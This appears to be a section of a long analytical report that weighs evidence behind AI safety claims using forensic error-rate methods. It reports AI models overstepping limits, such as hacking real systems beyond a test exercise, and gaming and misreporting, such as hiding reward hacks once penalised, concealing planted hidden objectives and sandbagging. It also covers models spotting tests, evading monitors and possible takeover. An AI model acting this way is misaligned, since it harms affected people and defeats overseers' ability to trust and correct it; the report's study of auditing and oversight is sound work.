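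This claim can be shown false, but it is much narrower than the original. It covers only false reports about code, so a model could pass the test while flattering its users or misleading them about medicine. If the company wants to say that the method makes models "more honest", it needs more tests of this kind and an explanation of why they together show honesty. Otherwise it leaves the kind of analytical gap that got the experts' testimony excluded in Joiner.

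### A test passed for the wrong reason

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch reward hacking, so a natural test of a training method is whether the model discusses hacking less often after training.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which that test would have given the wrong answer. The training accidentally penalised the model for writing about taking shortcuts in its reasoning. Google reports, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), that hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent during training. But features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

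If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model didn't mention about 46 of the 126, compared with 11 of the original 100. Anyone who judged the training by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

In a comparable run where the scoring could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is only one small run and one comparison, but it agrees with an earlier experiment that Carlsmith cites, in which training against bad intentions in a model's reasoning hid the reward hacking without removing it. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not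 penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The test failed because training had acted directly on what the test measured. The second measure, taken from the solutions, was informative because the penalty did not apply to it. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes training a model against a detector from using the detector only to check the finished model. But keeping the detector out of training may not be enough. The UK team that repeated Anthropic's experiment found that a common training setting, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, led models to hack while writing as though they were solving the problem properly.

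Tests of this kind also depend on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### Whether success on weak systems carries over

The generalisation claim is that today's methods for keeping models honest will carry over to far more capable ones. The best-known argument against relying on it, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", is that developers will have only one attempt at the system that matters, and success on weaker systems cannot show that the attempt will work. Carlsmith discusses several similar arguments.

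Developers most want to know whether a highly capable AI would refrain from seizing power when it really could, and they cannot safely find out by giving it the chance. Carlsmith accepts this but replies that people often predict behaviour they have never observed. He can be confident, before ever handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him with it. The example shows that behaviour in an untried situation can be predictable, but it doesn't show that an AI's would be, because people know a great deal about how humans behave around knives, and Bob isn't behaving well just to get a knife, as an AI might to gain power.

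The argument therefore needs a reason to expect behaviour to change when the opportunity is real. One reason is that a more capable system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, or alter its internal workings to defeat the tools researchers use to read them. Another is that new abilities bring problems that weaker systems never had. Carlsmith takes both seriously, but answers that researchers can study each new level of capability directly, provided that systems at that level do not gain a way to take over as soon as they exist. Leike similarly treated success with weak systems as necessary but not sufficient evidence that stronger ones will be safe. He wrote that a team which can't win on "easy mode" should not expect to win on "hard mode", and he left developers with the burden of proving each new system safe.

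The argument gets its force from its next premise, that the first serious failure may be unrecoverable. Engineers usually learn from crashes, but nobody could learn from an AI that had already taken control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Google's accidental penalty is a small example of this, since the failure did no reported harm and gave the company a reason to avoid such penalties. But Google could detect that failure, and Yudkowsky worries about the first one that nobody detects in time.

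The last premise is that developers would need to understand such a system extremely well before building it, and that experiments on weaker systems cannot give them that understanding. Carlsmith agreed that they would need to understand it deeply, but pointed out that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely through work they could check by experiment or mathematics. Leike put more weight on iteration, in which researchers start with a system that roughly works and a measure of improvement, then make many small changes and keep those that help. He acknowledged that any such measure eventually stops being useful if people optimise for it too hard, as happened quickly in Google's training run.

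Both also want to make the critical attempt easier. People would first align a system good enough to do alignment research, then use its help to align a vastly superhuman one. The first system could be much weaker, and researchers could check its work and keep it off the internet. But its research would shape the next generation of AI. Leike warned that this would also give AI systems a path to power over humans, so people would have to scrutinise the research closely.

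Together these replies refute the strong conclusion that work on weak systems is no evidence at all. They do not refute the weaker conclusion that no amount of success on weak systems can establish, without further argument, that a method will work on much stronger ones. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anything important changes abruptly as systems get stronger, and whether people would notice in time.

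Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) contains a cautious version of the generalisation claim. The company's alignment team thinks progress on current models has "a good chance of directly transferring" to future systems that can substantially speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. This claim covers only the next stage of AI and allows for failure. An expert who cites it to support methods for overseeing far superhuman systems is claiming more than the team did.

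### What would favour each side

Researchers could test Christiano and Leike's optimistic view by settling on an alignment method before a new generation of models arrives and publishing the failure rate they expect. The checks would have to include situations that the models could not tell apart from real use. The optimistic view would gain support if such predictions held over several large jumps in capability and new problems appeared first in mild forms. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if methods worked well up to some level of capability and then failed without warning, especially if the usual measures still looked good at the time.

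Some experiments can imitate the gap between a capable AI and its less capable overseers. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then asking physicists from other fields to recover those results with the model's help. The physicists could not judge the work unaided, but the organisers would know the right answers. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and measuring whether AI help lets those people spot more. If oversight methods failed even in these tests, where the overseers lack only specialist knowledge, that would be strong evidence against the generalisation claim. Success would be weaker evidence for it, because the model may have no reason to mislead anyone.

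Pessimistic views are also hard to test. Someone who expects methods to work on weak systems and fail on strong ones can accept every success so far, and can call each new model weak once the methods have worked on it. To make this view testable, pessimists would have to name in advance a level of capability and a kind of failure they expect by that level, preferably a survivable one. Optimists should likewise say in advance how many failed predictions would change their minds. Even then, the generalisation claim can be tested only if someone can still tell when a model far more capable than its overseers is lying.

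## Error rates: testing auditors on faults planted in advance

Researchers can measure how well people detect a deceptive model by training a fault into a model, giving it to auditors who do not know what the fault is, and comparing the auditors' report with the truth. They can then calculate an error rate for the claim that an audit would find a hidden objective if the model had one.

Forensic examiners worked for decades without such tests, and some estimated their own accuracy in unsound ways. *Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) retells a story from Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, who asked a firearms examiner in 2008 for the error rate of his method. The examiner said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit made a subtler version of the same mistake and testified to an error rate of one in 11 million.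 The unit had made about 11 million identifications in eleven years and knew of one that was wrong. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), points out that this figure assumes every mistake had been discovered.

An AI company that says its audits have never missed a hidden objective relies on the same assumption. If an audit misses an objective and the model does nothing conspicuous afterwards, the company will record the audit as a success.

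### Two kinds of error and the base rate

An auditor's false positive rate is the share of clean models that the auditor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of faulty models that the auditor passes. An outsider needs both rates, because an auditor who flags every model has a false negative rate of zero.

Even both rates together do not give the chance that a flagged model is faulty, which also depends on the base rate, or how common the fault is among the models the auditor examines. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a hidden objective, and an audit catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and the audit flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 575 flagged models, about 14 per cent, have a hidden objective. In general,

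share of flagged models that are faulty = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of faulty models that the audit catches and *f* the false positive rate. If 30 models in 100 had hidden objectives, the same audit would be right about 87 per cent of the models it flagged.

The audit passes the other 9,425 models, of which 20, or about 0.2 per cent, have a hidden objective. A company could truthfully announce that a model which passes its audit is 99.8 per cent likely to be clean, though the likelihood was already 99 per cent before the audit.

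Nobody knows the base rate of hidden objectives in real models, just as nobody knows how often the suspect's gun really fired the bullet in firearms cases. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports likelihood ratios, which do not depend on the base rate. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the fault is present than if it is absent. In the example above, the audit flags 80 per cent of faulty models and 5 per cent of clean ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 16. This moves someone who started at odds of 1 to 99 to 16 to 99, the same 14 per cent as before, and someone who started at even odds to 16 to 1.

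### Blind tests of firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether a particular gun fired them. In 2009 the National Research Council told Congress that examiners could narrow down the type of gun, but that there were too few studies to show how reliably they could identify the individual gun. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found that firearms analysis still fell short of scientific validity, because only one study had a suitable design. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) still presents the 2009 conclusion to federal judges.

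PCAST called for black-box studies, which measure how often examiners' answers are right without looking at how they reach them. It said many examiners should judge many samples like those in real cases, and neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with should know the correct answers. The researchers should commit to their analysis in advance, have no stake in the result and release their data. A second group of researchers should then get similar results.

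These demands matter because a test's design can greatly change the error rate it measures. In four earlier studies, examiners matched bullets or cartridge cases to a small set of guns that always included the right one. They could succeed by picking the closest match, and they made 2 false matches in more than 10,000 answers. The Miami-Dade police laboratory ran a similar test but included two bullets from a gun that was not in the set. On those two bullets, examiners made 4 false matches and 188 correct eliminations, so about 2 per cent of their definite answers were wrong, roughly a hundred times the earlier rate.

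The one study that satisfied PCAST came from the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. In it, 218 examiners made separate comparisons, many of which had no match. They declared 22 false matches in 2,178 comparisons between cartridge cases from different guns, or 1 per cent. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 errors and most examiners made none, so the average describes few of the people tested.

The Department of Justice announced that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations, and it denies that only studies of this kind can establish validity. It argues that an error rate from one experiment does not apply to every laboratory and case. It also says that experiments leave out safeguards such as a check by a second examiner, and that false positive rates across all the relevant studies are "around 1% or less in most cases".

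A second examiner is a useful safeguard only if that person works independently. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites the only empirical study of such checks in firearms work. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when that examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The study used real cases, so it could not show which examiner was right. If a company has a colleague confirm an audit after reading its findings, it should expect a similar drop in how often the colleague disagrees.

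### What to do with "inconclusive"

The 1 per cent figure also depends on how researchers treat inconclusive answers. In the Ames study, examiners answered "inconclusive" to 735 of the 2,178 non-matching comparisons. The error rate is 1.5 per cent if researchers drop those answers and 35 per cent if they count them as errors.

Later tests show the same effect. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of 173 volunteers on bullets and cartridge cases from guns chosen to make the task hard. Guyll and colleagues tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from guns that had been in ordinary circulation. Scurich and Albright analysed a commercial proficiency test from 2023 in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the suspect gun. The table leaves out one of these bullets, which was easy because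 it came from a different type of gun. All the figures are for samples that did not match, so "match" was always the wrong answer.

| Test | False matches | Inconclusive | Correct eliminations | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, definite answers only | Error rate if inconclusives are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Ames study, in PCAST | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
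| Guyll and colleagues | 5 | 323 | 572 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 2023 proficiency test, in Scurich and Albright | 161 | 407 | 272 | 19% | 37% | 68% |

PCAST preferred to calculate error rates from definite answers only, because those are what a jury normally hears. It imagined a method that gave 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. An error rate of 1 per cent would be misleading, since every definite answer was wrong. But dropping inconclusive answers can also make a method look more accurate than it is, because examiners then choose which questions count. *A call for open science in forensics* (Albright and Scurich, 2024) makes this criticism of the study by Chumbley and colleagues, where examiners avoided more than 40 per cent of the comparisons. It also objects that the examiners were volunteers, that many dropped out, and that some of the supposedly hard pairs came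 from visibly different types of gun.

Guyll and colleagues think an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong, because the examiner makes no claim about the gun, and they report these answers separately. Their examiners correctly eliminated 99.1 per cent of the non-matching pairs they decided, but only 63.5 per cent of all the non-matching pairs they saw. They gave an inconclusive answer to 36 per cent of non-matching pairs and 6.5 per cent of matching ones, so an inconclusive result made the odds of a different gun between five and six times higher. Such a result therefore favours the defendant, even if a prosecutor treats it as no result.

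According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), researchers have almost always scored "inconclusive" answers as correct. Examiners can therefore avoid errors on hard questions by giving that answer. *The Neglected Error* (2024) adds that the practice can also hide false negatives, since an examiner who would have wrongly ruled out a gun can answer "inconclusive" instead. Researchers had still not agreed on how to score these answers by 2025. The National Academies point judges to the Food and Drug Administration, which asks for two error rates when a diagnostic test gives unclear results, one counting them all as positive and the other counting them all as negative.

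The 19 per cent error rate in the 2023 proficiency test shocked the profession because earlier tests in the series had usually produced rates of 1 per cent or less. The president of the company that runs the tests has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Some examiners who made errors in 2023 had assumed that a match must be present, and others misunderstood their own laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers. Scurich and Albright do not treat 19 per cent as the error rate in real cases, because nobody has shown that the test was as hard as casework, and some kits contained better-marked bullets than others. The earlier rates of 1 per cent or less should not be treated as error rates in real cases either.

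AI auditors will also have cases they cannot decide. Suppose a team examines 50 models with planted faults, identifies the fault in 10, declares 2 clean and cannot decide about the other 38. It could report a false negative rate of 4 per cent (2 of 50), 17 per cent (2 of 12, leaving out the undecided models) or 80 per cent (40 of 50, counting them as misses). If the claim was that the audit would find the fault, the right figure is 80 per cent, because the audit failed to find it in 40 models. The 4 per cent figure is more useful to a developer who holds back every undecided model. The team should publish all three counts so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

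### Four teams and one model

Alignment researchers call this kind of blind trial an auditing game. The best-known example is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in 2025. They wanted a model with the hidden objective of getting high ratings from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training, even where those ratings were mistaken.

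The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those quirks, and it also exploited the quirks they had held back. This suggests it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. Only the first three teams found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, probing the model with unusual prompts and using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns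 people can interpret.

In one of the prompting tricks described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model is trained to keep its secret when it writes as the assistant, so it may reveal more when it writes as someone else.

Three of the four teams in the game succeeded, a rate of 75 per cent, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 per cent. If the true rate were 19 per cent, three or more teams would still succeed about one time in forty, and if it were 99.4 per cent, at least one would fail about as often. Four teams are therefore too few to distinguish an auditing process that usually fails from one that almost always works.

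The result also doesn't establish that access made the difference. If access were irrelevant and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the weights. Access is still a plausible explanation, because the other three teams could search the documents used to plant the objective. An outside auditor with only a customer's access to a commercial model is in the same position as the team without the weights.

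More teams would have narrowed the interval, but only for this model. All four teams investigated the same hidden objective, so the result doesn't show how well they would do with a different one, or how often they would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues tested on a much larger scale by building 56 faulty models and replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and made four versions of each. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

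The agent questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then submits ten guesses. Another AI model checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which has a helper model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. With that tool, the agent succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, which implies only about 31 per cent on models that had learned it from conversations.

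Success also depended on the behaviour. Using conversation alone, the agent noticed an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Given summaries from another automated auditor, it noticed the deference more often (41) and the concern for animal welfare less often (37). A company that quotes one detection rate for its audit should therefore have to say which faults that rate covers.

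These rates also make a clean report less reassuring. Suppose 10 per cent of models had a hidden behaviour, and an auditor detected 35.5 per cent of them and never raised a false alarm. A model that passed would still have a 6.7 per cent chance of having the hidden behaviour. At the best tool's detection rate of 58 per cent, the chance would be 4.5 per cent.

Even the 58 per cent overstates how well the agent audits. An investigation can count as successful with nine wrong guesses, and a developer who received such a list would have to work out which item was real. The figures also cannot provide a false positive rate, because every one of the 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was instructed to find one. The early firearms studies had the same weakness, since the right gun was always in the set.

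Clean models would give a false-positive rate, provided they had been through similar training with harmless material. Otherwise an auditor could score well by noticing that somebody had tampered with a model, without finding out what was wrong. The auditors should also not know how many models are clean.

Some tools gave good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but did not help the agent using them. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, could not separate its useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. Companies could apply this finding immediately by testing the whole audit, including whoever interprets the results, instead of relying on a detection tool's score.

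### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers plant a fault quickly, usually with training material about a single behaviour. An unintended hidden objective might develop slowly, over a long training process with many other goals, and might be tangled up with the model's useful abilities. An auditor could become very good at spotting planted faults and still miss unintended ones. The inference from planted faults to natural ones would then have the same gap as the inference from mice to Robert Joiner.

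Some evidence suggests that planting a fault leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple tools recovered the subject of the training material from some models that had learned from documents. In their own tests, the best tool found faults planted with documents almost three times as often as faults planted with conversations, which also suggests that planting leaves traces. Given such a large difference between two artificial methods, we can't assume that natural faults will resemble those planted by either.

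Error rates measured on planted faults could be higher or lower than those on genuine ones. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025) tested ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance in five models, with mixed success. The Institute suggests that genuine cases might be easier to catch.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing tools which helped the agent on their easier models often made it worse on the harder ones. The rankings of the tools changed with the method of planting faults, so there is little reason to trust them for faults that nobody planted. This weakens the argument that auditing games can still show which tool is probably best for real faults, even if the percentages don't carry over.

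Tests with planted faults are useful for catching exaggeration. If a company says its audit would find any hidden objective and the audit misses most planted ones, the claim is false as stated. The company can still argue that naturally arising objectives are easier to find than planted ones, but it needs evidence for that. A good score is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the audit can find some hidden objectives under favourable conditions.

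Researchers could narrow the gap by creating the conditions for a fault without choosing the fault. The Anthropic experiment on reward hacking worked roughly this way, since nobody had taught the models the sabotage that followed. Researchers could give auditors models from such experiments, along with models whose training had no exploitable shortcuts. But the ground truth may be incomplete, because researchers who let a fault develop, rather than planting it, have to discover what it is and may miss part of it.

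Companies could also save models that turn out to have accidental faults, such as the one from Google's run with the misplaced penalty, and use them to test auditors later. But the collection would include only faults that somebody had already noticed. It would leave out the faults that are hardest to notice, just as the FBI's figure of one in 11 million left out its unnoticed mistakes.

Auditors who know they are being tested may also search harder than they would in a routine check before a release. Some organisations avoid this by hiding tests among ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center does this with its firearms examiners, and American airport security officials send weapons through their own checkpoints in passengers' luggage. An AI company could slip a few altered models into its normal audits. This would measure the auditors' everyday performance, though the faults would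 still be artificial.

The most informative experiment would plant the same objective by several methods, from a short burst of documents at the end of training to weak incentives spread throughout it. Researchers could then see how the detection rate changes as the method becomes more like ordinary training. If the rate fell at every step, the figures from today's auditing games would probably be too optimistic. If it levelled off well before the last step, a company would have some grounds for applying its measured detection rate to models that nobody had altered.

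## Rare failures: how little a clean record shows

An auditing game measures how often auditors find a planted fault. The low-risk verdict is that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe as its developer now uses it, and no such catastrophe has ever happened. The most obvious evidence for the verdict is a clean record, meaning the developer has run the model many times without disaster.

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record counts against any value of *p* that would have made such a record unlikely. If "unlikely" means less than 5 per cent, the largest value that remains plausible is the solution of

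(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean trials therefore rule out risks above about 3 per cent, and ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. The true risk may be far below the limit, or zero, but no one can establish that from the record alone.

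Even 1 in 10,000 is a huge risk per task for a model that does millions of tasks. Suppose the model will do *N* tasks in total, and the company wants the chance of any catastrophe to stay below 1 per cent. The risk per task must then be below about 0.01/*N*. Setting 3/*n* equal to that gives *n* = 300*N*, so the company would need 300 clean trials for every task the model will do.

### What aircraft and reactor engineers concluded

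Engineers faced this problem when computers took over the controls of airliners. Aviation authorities want failures that would destroy the aircraft to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

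They also rejected the use of two separately written versions of a program as a way to avoid long testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had shown that separate programmers often make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing that two versions are independent at this level would take as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

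Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. They argued that good development practice and the success of earlier products can add some confidence, but not enough to support a claim of only one failure in a billion hours.

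Regulators still had to decide which systems to approve. DO-178B, the software standard that American aviation authorities accepted, does not require a failure probability for software, because its drafters found no method they could trust for estimating one. It requires more rigorous development and checking as the consequences of a failure get worse. British nuclear regulators were wary of any claim that software would fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was called on. The builders of the Sizewell B power station therefore aimed for roughly that figure in its computerised shutdown system, and added a second shutdown system that did not depend on software.

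Sizewell's approach is easier to check, because engineers can run tens of thousands of simulated emergencies. The aviation approach relies on evidence about how people wrote the software, and Littlewood and Strigini objected that nobody knew how much good practice improves reliability.

AI developers can run trials more easily than either industry can. A company can run 30,000 conversations in an afternoon, but it is much harder to make those conversations meet the assumptions behind the 3/*n* rule.

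### Repeats of the same trial

If a company runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the company has run only 300 independent trials. A clean record then puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 10,000.

Failures cluster in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

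Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another set of hacking tests, in which failures were far rarer. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. The two counts cover different models and different kinds of misconduct, but the gap between one run in five and one transcript in 47,000 is still too large to ignore. A company whose tests left out the dangerous scenario could build up a long clean record and then release a model that fails one time in five when that scenario arises.

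### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, so its test results may not show how it will behave in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

On the most pessimistic reading, a model's good behaviour when it suspects a test is no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. A company with 30,000 clean trials would then have only 1,200 that count, and its upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. This is probably too harsh, since a model can suspect a test and behave as it would have otherwise. But a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concedes that, in its own audits, choosing transcripts in which the model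 voices no suspicion is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens alignment tests most when the model is dangerous. He has a good point, because a model with nothing to hide behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and the tests exist to catch models that do have something to hide. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, disagreed with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, mainly about the effect of this suspicion.

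AISI replayed its hacking scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which is some evidence against the explanation that it attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also described the scenario as a test more often. They may be safer, or they may behave better when a scenario looks like a test. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how realistic the scenario looks and see whether attacks become more common as the models describe it as a test less often.

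### Failures that nobody noticed

A clean record may contain failures that nobody noticed. If monitoring catches a share *d* of failures, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*), so missing half of them doubles the limit. Companies rarely know *d* for the failures that matter most.

A record can look cleaner than it is when a search misses failures, as happened when Anthropic looked for break-ins. The company used an AI agent to search the 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't know about this incident when it published its February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6.

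The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The known incidents are also probably easier to find than any that remain. The number of trials is also smaller than 481 million, because a model with no internet connection cannot break into a website.

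### A new model every few months

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply only to the program that ran for those 1,000 hours, because fixing one fault can introduce another. AI companies replace whole models every few months, and they keep giving models access to more systems.

Anthropic's second full *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable, an unreleased model called Model 2, was somewhat stronger than Mythos 5. The *Risk Report* argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in these ones. This is reasonable if Anthropic trained them in similar ways, but the strength of the evidence then depends on how similar the models are as well as on the number of clean trials. Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations, noting that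 capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

### METR's review of Anthropic's verdict

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

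Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models trustworthy.

They criticized the argument much more than the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more serious, because a method that would return "low" whatever the actual risk gives an outsider almost no evidence.

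Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident that Anthropic would notice a failure.

METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers also knew Anthropic's answer before they gave theirs, like the second firearms examiners who rarely disagreed with the first. Their agreement is a second opinion on Anthropic's own evidence, and neither opinion has been checked against an outcome.

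A verdict that depends on a model's limited capability needs updating whenever capability grows, and it requires a way to measure that capability. By June, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the tests to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the model's occasional errors of judgment and on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

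METR has also reviewed Anthropic's separate verdicts on the risk that AI will automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can therefore judge the level of risk correctly but still be late to notice how fast it is changing.

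### What would count as "low" being wrong

Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If a company calls the risk "low" without giving a number, for example, nobody can say which outcomes would contradict the claim.

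Even a numerical estimate of a rare risk is hard to check against a clean record. Suppose the company means a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a year, and a critic puts the chance at 10 per cent. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 99.9 per cent if the company is right and 90 per cent if the critic is right. Such a year therefore shifts the odds towards the company by a factor of only 1.11. A catastrophe would shift them towards the critic by a factor of 100, but that evidence would come only after the harm had occurred.

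Pooling many verdicts is also slow. If each report counts as a trial that fails when a catastrophe follows within six months, showing that fewer than 1 per cent of "low" verdicts end in catastrophe would take about 300 of them without a failure. A company that issues two a year would need 150 years.

An outsider can test the reasons for the verdict much sooner. As Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic breaks each risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Multiplying these numbers is valid only if each already allows for the others. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one attack in 100. If their misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past all three. But if there is one chance in 1,000 that the model can evade every safeguard, the combined figure cannot be much below one in 1,000.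 Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to assuming that separately written aircraft programs fail independently.

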